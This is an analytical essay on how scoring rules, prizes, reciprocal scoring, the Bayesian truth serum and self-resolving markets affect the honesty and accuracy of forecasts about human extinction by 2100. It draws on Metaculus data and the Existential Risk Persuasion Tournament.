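Studies of ordinary forecasting disagree about whether people stay too close to the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. By their estimate, the forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the accurate weight of 0.13. This exaggerated their differences from the consensus, apparently because they were competing to be the most accurate. Some studies of financial analysts also find exaggeration, while others find forecasts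 too close to the consensus. Hiding forecasters' names may not solve the problem, since Marinovic and colleagues found even more disagreement in an anonymous survey than in the *Business Week* one.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when the audience expected them to be truthful. The first result suggests that people would be less truthful about extinction, because most start out fairly sure that it won't happen soon. But the experiment's audiences could check each report against the outcome, so it can't show how people behave when nobody will be able to check.

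### Prizes for the top places

Competition creates other distortions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution of possible answers to each question, faced 30 other players. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when forecasting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. Distorting a forecast lowers the expected score but makes the score more variable, which helps when only the top places count. The benefit of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably once a tournament had about ten questions.

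Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give a simpler example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes it has a 90% chance, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead entered more than 90%, they would win if the event happened, which they think has an 80% chance. In the same contest on an extinction question, forecasters would have an incentive to undercut each other, because the lowest forecast wins whenever anyone is alive to receive the prize.

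Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better scores bring a higher chance of winning. This would not fix the incentives on an extinction question, because no forecaster would be alive to win a draw held after extinction.

Metaculus has since changed its scoring in ways that address some of these problems:

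- **Concentrated prizes.** Under a formula introduced in 2021, some tournaments gave one user more than 90% of the money, according to Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Metaculus adopted the current rule, based on squared Peer scores, in March 2024. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, applied this rule to past tournaments and found that the top forecaster's average share would have fallen from 41% to 21%.
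- **Copying the community.** Sempere and Lawsen thought that someone could reach Metaculus's top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question. Metaculus stopped using the points behind that ranking as its main score in late 2023. Averaging Peer scores makes sheer volume less useful, but copying still pays once the community prediction is visible.
- **Withholding information.** The ten highest-ranked users commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of about 9%. One told Sempere and Lawsen that they had become less willing to comment, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. Peer scores do not fix this, because they add up to zero and any help given to a rival has a cost. Medals for comments now provide some reward for sharing.

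The squared prize still rewards risk, mostly for people with low totals. Suppose a forecaster can take a gamble that adds or subtracts 100 Peer points with equal probability. The gamble raises the average squared score by 1% for someone with a total of 1,000 and doubles it for someone with a total of 100. Metaculus also awards medals to fixed percentages of forecasters, so a user just below the cutoff for gold has a reason to gamble even without prize money. Sempere and Lawsen warned that the value of a high rank elsewhere can outweigh a site's own prizes, and suggested keeping winners anonymous.

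Almost none of this applies to the 2100 question. A forecaster can't win a tournament with it this year, and an extreme number won't lift them above a medal cutoff. They also have no competitive reason to hide a good argument about extinction, since a rival who uses it won't gain any points for more than seventy years. But the lack of near-term rewards also gives people who forecast for money or rank a reason to work on other questions.

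### Whether the low forecasters were joking

Active Metaculus users have disagreed about how seriously to take the argument for entering the "lowest possible probability" of extinction. In an online discussion, one of the site's most active users said some people had joked about forecasting low because they wouldn't get a score if everyone was dead. This user hoped they were joking. Another very active user thought several of them were serious, and cared more about feeling smart for gaming the system than about the possible consequences of an inaccurate forecast.

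Both users knew the site well, but they were describing other people's motives and didn't say how many people had them. The forecasts can't settle the disagreement, since an entry of 0.1% looks the same whatever the motive. Greater skill or gaming by experienced users could help explain why Metaculus forecasters with better records have given lower figures than the community as a whole.

At least one forecaster has openly reasoned this way on another subject. CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site about technology and security, asked whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A user called yagudin, in the top 1% of the site's forecasters, commented that a yes would bring a lot of points, while a no would probably take five years to confirm, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Sempere and Lawsen took this to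 mean that yagudin had stopped reporting honest probabilities.

The incentive in that case pushed the forecast up, because only a yes could bring a reward soon. If five years was long enough for yagudin to stop caring, a score due in 2100 should hardly influence such a person. They might still enter 0.1% because the enjoyment of the trick, unlike the points, is immediate.

### An honesty norm in place of a score

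In the comments on Tamay's post, Pablo argued that people should treat gaming as "a form of defection" when a question has social value, and that those who do it should feel bad about it. Defection here means gaining a few points or some amusement while harming a group that relies on everyone's cooperation. The harm is a less accurate public estimate of a risk that people may want to reduce.

One dishonest forecaster barely changes a median of about 1,800 entries, but many can change it substantially. Suppose some forecasters enter 0.1% regardless of their beliefs and are otherwise typical of the group. If they make up 10% of forecasters, the published median will be the 44th percentile of the honest entries, which is probably close to what the median would be if everyone answered honestly. At 30%, it will be the 29th percentile, and at 50% it will be 0.1%. The effect is somewhat larger if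 the dishonest forecasters are mainly people with high estimates, who have the most points to gain. An honesty norm can therefore work even if a minority break it.

Forecasters also lose little by following the norm on a distant question. Sempere and Lawsen worried that in competitive tournaments, people who share information would fall behind those who don't, until less generous forecasters filled the top ranks. This can't happen on the 2100 question in most of its forecasters' lifetimes, because nobody's rank depends on it. They also reported that in 2021 Metaculus and Good Judgment Open had healthy communities that frowned on pursuing accuracy at other forecasters' expense, though they warned that this could change.

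Enforcing the norm is much harder, because users can criticise someone who announces a plan to game a question but can't identify someone who does it quietly. Criticism may even backfire. Pablo feared that discussing the strategy would give people the idea, or make them think everyone else was already using it. Someone who believes a third of forecasters are joking has less reason to think their own honest answer will be useful.

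Accusing people of defection is also less likely to sway those who distort their forecasts for what they consider good reasons. A user who enters 20% instead of 5%, hoping to attract more money to safety research, may consider this a public service. To uphold the norm, a community worried about extinction would have to condemn this as firmly as it condemns joke forecasts, and it may be reluctant to do so.

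Even if everyone followed a norm of honesty, it would replace only part of what a score does. On ordinary questions, scores also reward people for looking up evidence and updating their forecasts, and show readers whose judgement has been good. A user who honestly enters the first number that comes to mind on the 2100 question and never returns to it has still followed the norm.

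## Scoring forecasters against other people's judgements

A site that scores extinction forecasts against other people's answers instead of the outcome can reward forecasters within weeks. Forecasters can then expect to be alive to receive the reward, so the weight *w* no longer matters. But they now gain by guessing what other people will say, which may differ from what they believe.

### How reciprocal scoring works

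Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method for questions that nobody can check, or that nobody can check soon enough. It has four steps:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each person researches the question, discusses it within their team and enters a forecast.
3. When forecasting ends, the organiser calculates the median forecast of each team.
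4. Each person receives more money the closer their own forecast is to the other team's median.

If the payment falls with the squared distance between a forecast and the other team's median, the best forecast is the average of the values that median might take, weighted by their probability. Someone who thinks the median is equally likely to be 2% or 6% should enter 4%. Their own belief about extinction matters only if it helps them predict the other team's median.

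Accuracy is supposed to bring the two teams' forecasts together. The teams can't talk to each other, so they can't agree on an arbitrary answer such as 7%. But they can read the same evidence, so the most natural way for them to match is for each to give the answer that careful study of the evidence supports.

Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can enter zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of the three numbers, including zero, is stable once everyone expects it. But if Anna always does the modelling, and the other two know that someone in the group does, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too, so 500 million is the only stable answer.

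One conscientious person is enough in this example only because the prize requires everyone to match. Under the median rule that Karger and colleagues recommend, one person like Anna in a team of twelve hardly moves the median, and if the rest enter zero, entering zero still earns the reward. The example also assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer, but people who have studied extinction for years disagree by factors of ten or more.

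In a more formal model in the same paper, forecasters care about being right as well as about the prize, so each enters a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. A forecaster who believes 10%, expects 2% from the others and gives both goals equal weight enters 6%. If the prize matters nine times as much as being right, the forecast falls to 2.8%. Forecasters in the model expect others to give the same answer as they would, because each has a single unbiased piece of evidence and no reason to think that other people's evidence points elsewhere. Forecasters on extinction questions, however, often know that their view is unusual.

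Forecasters who are scored against other people's judgements may do better to leave out what only they know. Lehmann describes a game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognise the species. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If a forecaster is scored against a team of 50, and each member has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This should work for a fact that one person can find and pass on. But an argument about extinction that only a minority find convincing would barely move the median forecast, even if everyone had heard it.

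### An experiment with answers that arrived in weeks

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose answers would be known at the end of the month. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the oil price, the US stock market, the temperature in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide on one day. The researchers recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. For each question, people gave a best estimate and four other percentiles, such as the number they thought the answer had a 5% chance of falling below.

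The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would win a cash bonus. In the reciprocal group, the bonus would go to the five who came closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusual accuracy. The panel answered the same questions and competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. In the control group, the winners would be chosen at random.

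The table gives the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its average.

| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error across all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
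| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Both rewarded groups were more accurate than the control group. Their best estimates were about equally accurate, though the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the other when all five percentiles counted.

This is good evidence that a reciprocal reward makes people try about as hard as an ordinary one. But as Lehmann points out, the people in the reciprocal group were predicting the forecasts of a panel of experts, not each other's. They had reason to trust the experts' judgement more than their own, so looking for the truth was the obvious strategy. They may have done little else to predict the panel, since their median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 122,000, close to the 118,000 of the group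 scored against outcomes and far from the panel's 75,000.

On an extinction question, the panel could not earn prizes for matching reality or look up last week's figures. The superforecasters' records may also be less relevant. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, two of the researchers behind reciprocal scoring, acknowledge this problem in *False Dichotomy Alert*, which they wrote with Lu. They explain that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers had a probability between about 10% and 90%. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their selection and training methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and nobody has tested how well such teams cope with extreme risks.

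### Two teams that agreed about COVID-19

A second study was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two combinations. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so the researchers paid each person according to how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

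The teams ranked the policies similarly, although they never communicated. The rank correlation between their estimates of lives saved was 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would mean an identical order. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 in 2020.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%. That is reassuring, but these forecasters had little reason to think that the other team saw the pandemic very differently.

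The forecasts of total deaths show that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. The median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring rewarded people for matching the other team, even when both teams were wrong. An ordinary scoring rule would have penalised these forecasts, though it might not have produced better ones.

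### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed applying the method to threats to humanity's survival. From June to October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, used it in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, revised them in teams and wrote down their reasons.

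Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. According to a post on AI risk by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, reciprocal scoring applied to questions about years after 2030. Unlike in the COVID-19 study, participants gave their own probability of extinction and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only these predictions counted towards the reciprocal score.

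Scoring forecasters only on how well they predicted other people's answers removed the reason to move their own forecasts towards the crowd, but it also removed the direct reward for making those forecasts honest. Someone who believed the probability was 10% could enter 0.1% as their own view and still receive full marks by correctly predicting everyone else's answers. The organisers therefore paid forecasters for related work, but mostly not for the opinions behind the published extinction figures.

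The table shows median probabilities for 2100. The tournament counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction, so its questions were slightly easier to resolve yes than questions about strict extinction. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
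| From any cause | 1% | 6% |
| From AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| From AI, according to the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The experts in the two AI rows are AI specialists. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, a thousandth of the lowest probability Metaculus accepts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* considered whether these numbers were low because nobody can win a prize after extinction, and thought this unlikely. It argued that most of the money was for other things, and that people with good records can give honest answers without being paid for them. It also argued that forecasters had very little to gain by lowering their answers, because survival until 2100 would hardly show whether 0.4% or 3% had been the better forecast. The first two arguments are reasonable, but the third assumes that the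 published numbers were sincere. Someone who privately believed 30% would have had more to gain from a low answer.

The money probably affected participants' effort more than their honesty. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts had dropped out. One participant who stayed said they did so because they had made a commitment, wanted more forecasting in the world, and wanted the money offered for performing well and keeping at it.

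### Whether good predictors of others deserve more trust

If people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good at predicting extinction, the last row of the table would suggest that even the superforecasters' 0.38% is too high. But the row covers only 16 superforecasters and five experts. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar also found that superforecasters had better reciprocal scores only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may simply know each other's views.

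Many people also assume that others think as they do. This works well for people with typical views and badly for people with unusual ones, so a reciprocal score partly measures how typical a person is. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. This error doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

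By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risks. If good reciprocal scorers gave low estimates because they were better forecasters in general, the more accurate participants should have given low estimates too, but so far they haven't.

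### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed another way to reward people without knowing the outcome. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

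Suppose a group is asked whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. Before forming a view, everyone thinks that either 40% or 10% of the group will say yes, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who comes to believe the answer is yes should treat their own view as evidence that others share it, and will predict that 34% will say yes. Someone who comes to believe the answer is no will predict 22%.

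| Actual share saying yes | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

A person who believes yes puts the chance that the first row is correct at 80%. They expect to score +0.17 for saying yes and −0.12 for saying no. A person who believes no puts the chance at 40%, and expects −0.33 for saying yes and +0.02 for saying no. Both expect a higher score if they answer honestly, and the yes side can win even though it is the minority. Someone who only wanted to agree with the majority would always say no.

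Prelec's method guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium in a large group, assuming that people start with the same expectations and draw the same conclusions from holding the same view. Lehmann notes that data from other studies show people often start with very different expectations. Honesty isn't the only equilibrium either, and people who coordinate on a false answer can earn at least as much. Above all, the method rewards people for revealing their opinions, so if everyone is badly mistaken about extinction, it will collect their mistaken opinions without correcting them.

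The formula is hard to explain, so researchers have mostly told people that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it usually works. In one study, people who didn't have to pay said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people whose donations were real gave 44%. A third group, who were told that honesty would maximise their reward, said they would donate 47%. The effect was weaker in an experiment in which students voted on whether to fund a public good. 81% voted yes when the vote was hypothetical, 66% after the same kind of assurance and 40% when the money was real. The assurance affected only women and people without experience of such experiments.

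A forecasting site could easily make the same promise on an extinction question. But its most active users are likely to read the scoring rules and find that the promise is true only if everyone else is honest too.

### How many people a self-resolving market needs

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a self-resolving market that produces a single forecast instead of a collection of opinions. It pays participants for moving the forecast closer to the final one, except for the last few participants, who get a flat fee.

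The flat fee is meant to discourage forecasters from misleading others. A forecaster earns a lot by moving the forecast a long way if the final forecaster agrees with the move, so they might exaggerate and hope that later forecasters believe them. This temptation shrinks as more people add their own evidence afterwards, because each of them reduces the effect of the exaggeration. The market therefore pays a person according to the final forecast only if enough people forecast between that person and the final forecaster. Otherwise, it pays the flat fee.

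The number of later forecasters needed depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose each person sees one independent clue about whether humanity will go extinct that points the right way 80% of the time. By a formula in the paper, 21 later clues guarantee that someone who files a false report will still expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their true belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Evidence about extinction is probably weaker still, so the market might need many hundreds of people. The Metaculus question on 2100 has attracted about 1,800 forecasters, so this may be possible.

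Srinivasan and colleagues' proof relies on five assumptions. Two are a shared starting point and independent evidence, which extinction forecasters are unlikely to have. Everyone must also be rational and care only about their expected payment. Different clues must lead to different beliefs, and every clue must be at least somewhat informative but not close to conclusive. Standard prediction markets rely on most of these assumptions too, but traders there can profit from correcting a mistake that everyone else has made. In a self-resolving market, a forecaster who is right about extinction loses money if the final forecaster is wrong.

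### Asking the experts of 2100

Manifold users have set up markets on what experts in 2100 will call the right risk estimate for 2023 or 2024, so that the judges will know more than anyone does today. By then, experts should know how the relevant technologies developed and which dangers were real. They could also discover that humanity narrowly avoided a disaster, and conclude that the risk had been higher than people thought.

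A panel of experts can judge the earlier risk of extinction only if humanity has survived. Suppose someone in 2024 thinks the risk of extinction by 2100 is either 90% or 2%, with equal probability, for an overall estimate of 46%. If humanity survives, the 2% theory becomes much more likely, and an expert who started with the same two theories would now put the earlier risk at 10%. Extinction would have raised the estimate to 88%, but no panel would be left to report it. A trader who believes the risk is 46% should therefore predict that the panel will say 10%.

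Survival lowers the estimate much less when nobody takes very high risks seriously. If the risk is 20% under one theory and 2% under the other, the estimate falls only from 11% to 10%. Survival therefore mainly lowers the estimates of people who think extinction could be likely, whose views are the most important for these markets to capture.

The panel could avoid this by judging what estimate was reasonable given only the evidence available in 2024. In the first example, it would say 46%. But people find it hard to ignore what happened later, and a danger that never materialised tends to look less serious afterwards. There is also no way to check how much luck was involved. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know how lucky humanity has been to avoid a Third World War so far.

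These markets don't solve the problem of delay either, because they pay out in 2100. A market settled by a panel in 2035 could pay most traders within their lifetimes, and little of the extinction risk might come before then. But that panel would know much less than one in 2100. Its judgement would be similar to one step in a series of forecasts, with traders predicting the opinions of people almost as uncertain as they are.

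### When everyone makes the same mistake

All of these methods use someone's judgement in place of the outcome, so none of them can detect an error that everyone shares. Two teams that rely on the same misleading history will agree and be rewarded for it, and adding a third team from the same background won't expose the error.

The tournament has already produced a likely example. Its superforecasters were especially good at predicting each other, but they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. AI experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. Peter McCluskey, one of the tournament's superforecasters,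 recalled in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many of the others suspected recent progress was just another round of hype. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a participant for knowing about this suspicion, whether or not it was justified.

The format of a question can also bias everyone's answers in the same direction. In a related survey of the public, people who estimated extinction risk as odds, such as one in a million, gave numbers about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But if all participants see the same format, their agreement can't show how much it affected them.

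People might also settle on a number because it sounds respectable. Answering 1% lets forecasters take extinction seriously without seeming alarmist, and anyone who expects the other team to think so has a reason to give the same answer. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, people playing a simple game with this kind of reward soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better than the truth. A group paid a flat fee was more honest. However, the players could see exactly what each combination of answers would earn and had many rounds in which to learn, whereas extinction forecasters would have neither advantage.

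After four months of discussion and payments for persuading each other, few of the tournament's participants had changed their minds, and the experts' median forecast for extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. That is evidence against a strong pull towards respectability, at least when people's own forecasts don't affect their reciprocal scores. But it is also evidence against the idea that careful study will lead separate groups to the same answer. If the organisers had paid superforecasters for matching the experts' median, those who expected the experts to say 6% would have had an incentive to enter 6% while still believing 1%.

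Defenders of reciprocal scoring accept that it can fail but argue that the alternatives are worse. On an extinction question, the realistic alternative is an opinion given with no reward for accuracy, and people without that reward made worse forecasts in the 2021 experiment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that even modest improvements, limited to planning one to five years ahead, could save a massive number of lives. Tetlock and colleagues add that governments can't prepare fully for every conceivable disaster. Their priorities will depend on somebody's estimate of the probabilities, so it is worth trying to improve those estimates.

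This is a good argument for using reciprocal scoring to get people to do research and explain their reasoning, which it can reward within weeks, but a weaker one for believing the number they agree on. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction. The same results could show whether good reciprocal scorers are also better at predicting events that far ahead, although none of those events will be human extinction.

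## What the published extinction figures show about incentives

Forecasters on an extinction question get no cash, and if the answer is yes, nobody will be alive to receive any other reward. Metaculus and Manifold also pay no cash on most ordinary questions, but people will be alive to score those. Accuracy on ordinary questions therefore shows how much the lack of cash alone harms forecasts.

### Accuracy without cash

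*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 2004) compared prices for 208 American football games on TradeSports, where traders bet real money, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The prices were about equally accurate. The researchers suspected that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but on a play-money site the traders with the most to bet are those who have forecast well, while on a real-money site they may simply be rich. *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006), however, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events other than sports.

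Those comparisons are about twenty years old, but people still forecast well for small rewards. In early 2025, Manifold advertised that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, an AI system built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd against 1,130 human entrants. It also placed 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so most of them beat it. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), newer AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and the open problem is how far this success carries over to other kinds.

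An average error of 4 percentage points is small for an election but large for extinction, where it could be the difference between 1% and 5%. Accuracy on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts that run for decades. On 798 yes/no questions that Metaculus had resolved by about 2021, the community prediction had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.151 for forecasts made within a year of resolution and about 0.168 for earlier ones. Events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap grew with the time horizon.

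Users of PredictionBook, an older site with no rankings or prizes, also gave long-range forecasts that were too high. A correction fitted to their forecasts looking more than five years ahead would turn 20% into 6%. It would also turn 10% into less than zero, so it is useless for extinction. But it shows that long-range forecasts tend to be too high when people can check them. If extinction forecasts are too low, the reason must be something particular to extinction.

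### What incentives alone would do

If forecasters only want points, the odds they enter are *w* times the odds they believe, where *w* is the value they place on a point due after extinction relative to one due after survival. Three patterns should follow:

- Forecasts should fall more steeply than beliefs do between a catastrophe with many survivors and one with none.
- They should be lowest among the people who care most about points.
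- They should rise when people can collect a reward without anyone having to survive extinction.

Where the steep fall comes depends on why people want the points. People who want to be alive to enjoy their points would have little use for them after a catastrophe that kills 95% of humanity, so they would already give far too low a probability for that catastrophe. If they only want somebody to see their record, they would answer that question honestly and understate only the risk of extinction.

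### The 2100 question over time

The community prediction on jzima's question about extinction before 2100 has varied more than its steady 1% in 2025 suggests.

| Date | Community prediction |
|---|---|
| About 2023 | 1.4% |
| 4 March 2024 | 2% |
| 2024 or later, in a forum post and a reply to it | 0.3% and 0.5% |
| January 2025 | 1% |
| October and November 2025 | 1% |

The highest reading is almost seven times the lowest. The chance of collecting points after extinction would have been the same at every date, so a constant low weight can't explain the changes.

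A likelier reason is that the difference between these numbers hardly affects anyone's score. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1%, and values all points equally, loses about 0.7 Baseline points in expectation by entering 0.3% and about 0.5 by entering 2%. Even a conscientious forecaster has little reason to work out which of the three is best. The median can then drift as new forecasters join with different habits, or as Metaculus gives less weight to old forecasts.

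Forecasts on a question with a nearer deadline have moved even more. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities. The median forecast was 1% in October 2024, 7% in early 2025 and 2% in October 2025, by which time 142 people had answered.

In October 2024, when there were only 70 forecasters, Metaculus also displayed the mean, which was 13.2%. Since the median was 1%, the upper half of the forecasts must have averaged at least 25%. The forecasters were apparently split between those who thought extinction very unlikely and those who thought it a serious possibility. If few forecasts lay in between, a small number of new forecasters could have moved the median from 1% to 7%. Choosing the median over the mean changed the published figure by a factor of 13, which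 is more than most proposed incentive effects.

The AGI question closes in 2036, so its forecasters are much more likely to live to collect their points than those on the 2100 question. Those who care about points should therefore be more tempted to answer low on the AGI question, but its figure in October 2025 was twice as high. The AGI question assumes that a dangerous technology has arrived, which could account for some of the difference. But if AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2095, a 2% risk of extinction in the five years after it arrives implies at least a 1.8% risk before 2100. The figure for the 2100 question then looks slightly too low, though rounding could explain much of the gap.

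### From catastrophe to extinction

The incentive account is most successful at explaining the gap between forecasts of catastrophe and forecasts of extinction. The table compares Metaculus figures from October 2025 with the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Tournament participants mostly received no reward for the accuracy of their own extinction forecasts. A catastrophe here means the loss of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

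| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe figure divided by extinction figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, 2025 | 33% | 1% | 33 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| Experts, 2022 | 20% | 6% | 3.3 |

The fall is steepest on Metaculus, where points depend on survival. The superforecasters' medians imply that one catastrophe in nine would end in extinction. If Metaculus users believed the same, their honest forecast would be 3.7%, and a weight of about 0.26 would reduce it to 1%. With the experts' ratio, the honest forecast would be 9.9% and the weight would have to be about 0.09.

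But Metaculus's extinction figure is the same as the superforecasters'. The ratio is extreme because Metaculus users give such a high probability of catastrophe, which an incentive to understate extinction doesn't explain. Other recent groups have also given lower figures for catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of experts put it at 10% by 2100 in May and June 2026, and four AI models gave a median of 19% that September.

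The samples also differ, since the Metaculus catastrophe question had 413 forecasters and the extinction question had about 1,800. People who answer only one may have quite different views from people who answer both, so the ratio may not describe what any one person believes.

Comparing causes of catastrophe is a better test, because the reward after a near-extinction is the same whether AI or nuclear war brings it about. In Metaculus's series on global catastrophes, forecasters first estimate the chance of a catastrophe from each cause, then the chance that it becomes a near-extinction, killing at least 95% of people. In September 2023, the aggregate that Metaculus weights by track record gave these figures for the period to 2100:

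| Cause | Catastrophe | Near-extinction | Share of catastrophes that become near-extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens and other biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |

If forecasters cared about points only when they were alive to enjoy them, they might value a point after a near-extinction only one eighteenth as much as a point after a lesser catastrophe, because at most 5% of people survive the first and up to 90% survive the second. A reported share of 55% for AI would then reflect a belief of about 96%, and the 2% for nuclear war a belief of about 28%. Hardly anyone thinks more than a quarter of nuclear wars that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone.

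It is much more plausible that forecasters reported roughly what they believed. An AI that had killed a tenth of humanity might well keep killing, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. So the wish to be alive to collect points seems to have had little influence on these forecasts. The test doesn't rule out a different motive that applies only to total extinction, such as wanting someone to survive to admire the forecaster's record.

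The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) covers an outcome very close to extinction. By October 2025, it had a community prediction of 2% from 76 forecasters, twice the 1% for extinction from all causes. Both numbers could be correct only if at least half of these AI disasters left survivors in 2100. That seems too many, especially if a hostile AI was still at large.

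Incentives can't explain this discrepancy either. A forecaster would have less than one chance in a million of being among 5,000 survivors, and the survivors would be unlikely to keep Metaculus running, so points are practically worthless after near-extinction as well as extinction. Rounding may account for some of the difference, since 1.4% and 1.6% would appear as 1% and 2%. Also, most of the people who answered the extinction question never answered the other one.

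### Answers that don't fit together

Multiplying Metaculus's answers to several questions can give a higher extinction risk than its users give when asked directly. In about 2023, the Manifold trader jack built a chain of five such answers:

- a 50% chance of a weak form of AGI by the start of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that
- a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly
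- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people
- a 40% chance that extinction follows a collapse of that size

The product is a 3.6% chance of extinction within about a decade, but the forecast on the direct question was only 1.4% for the whole period to 2100. Jack acknowledged that the steps did not fit together exactly, since a bad transition need not kill anyone, but thought the true product should be higher because the steps were correlated.

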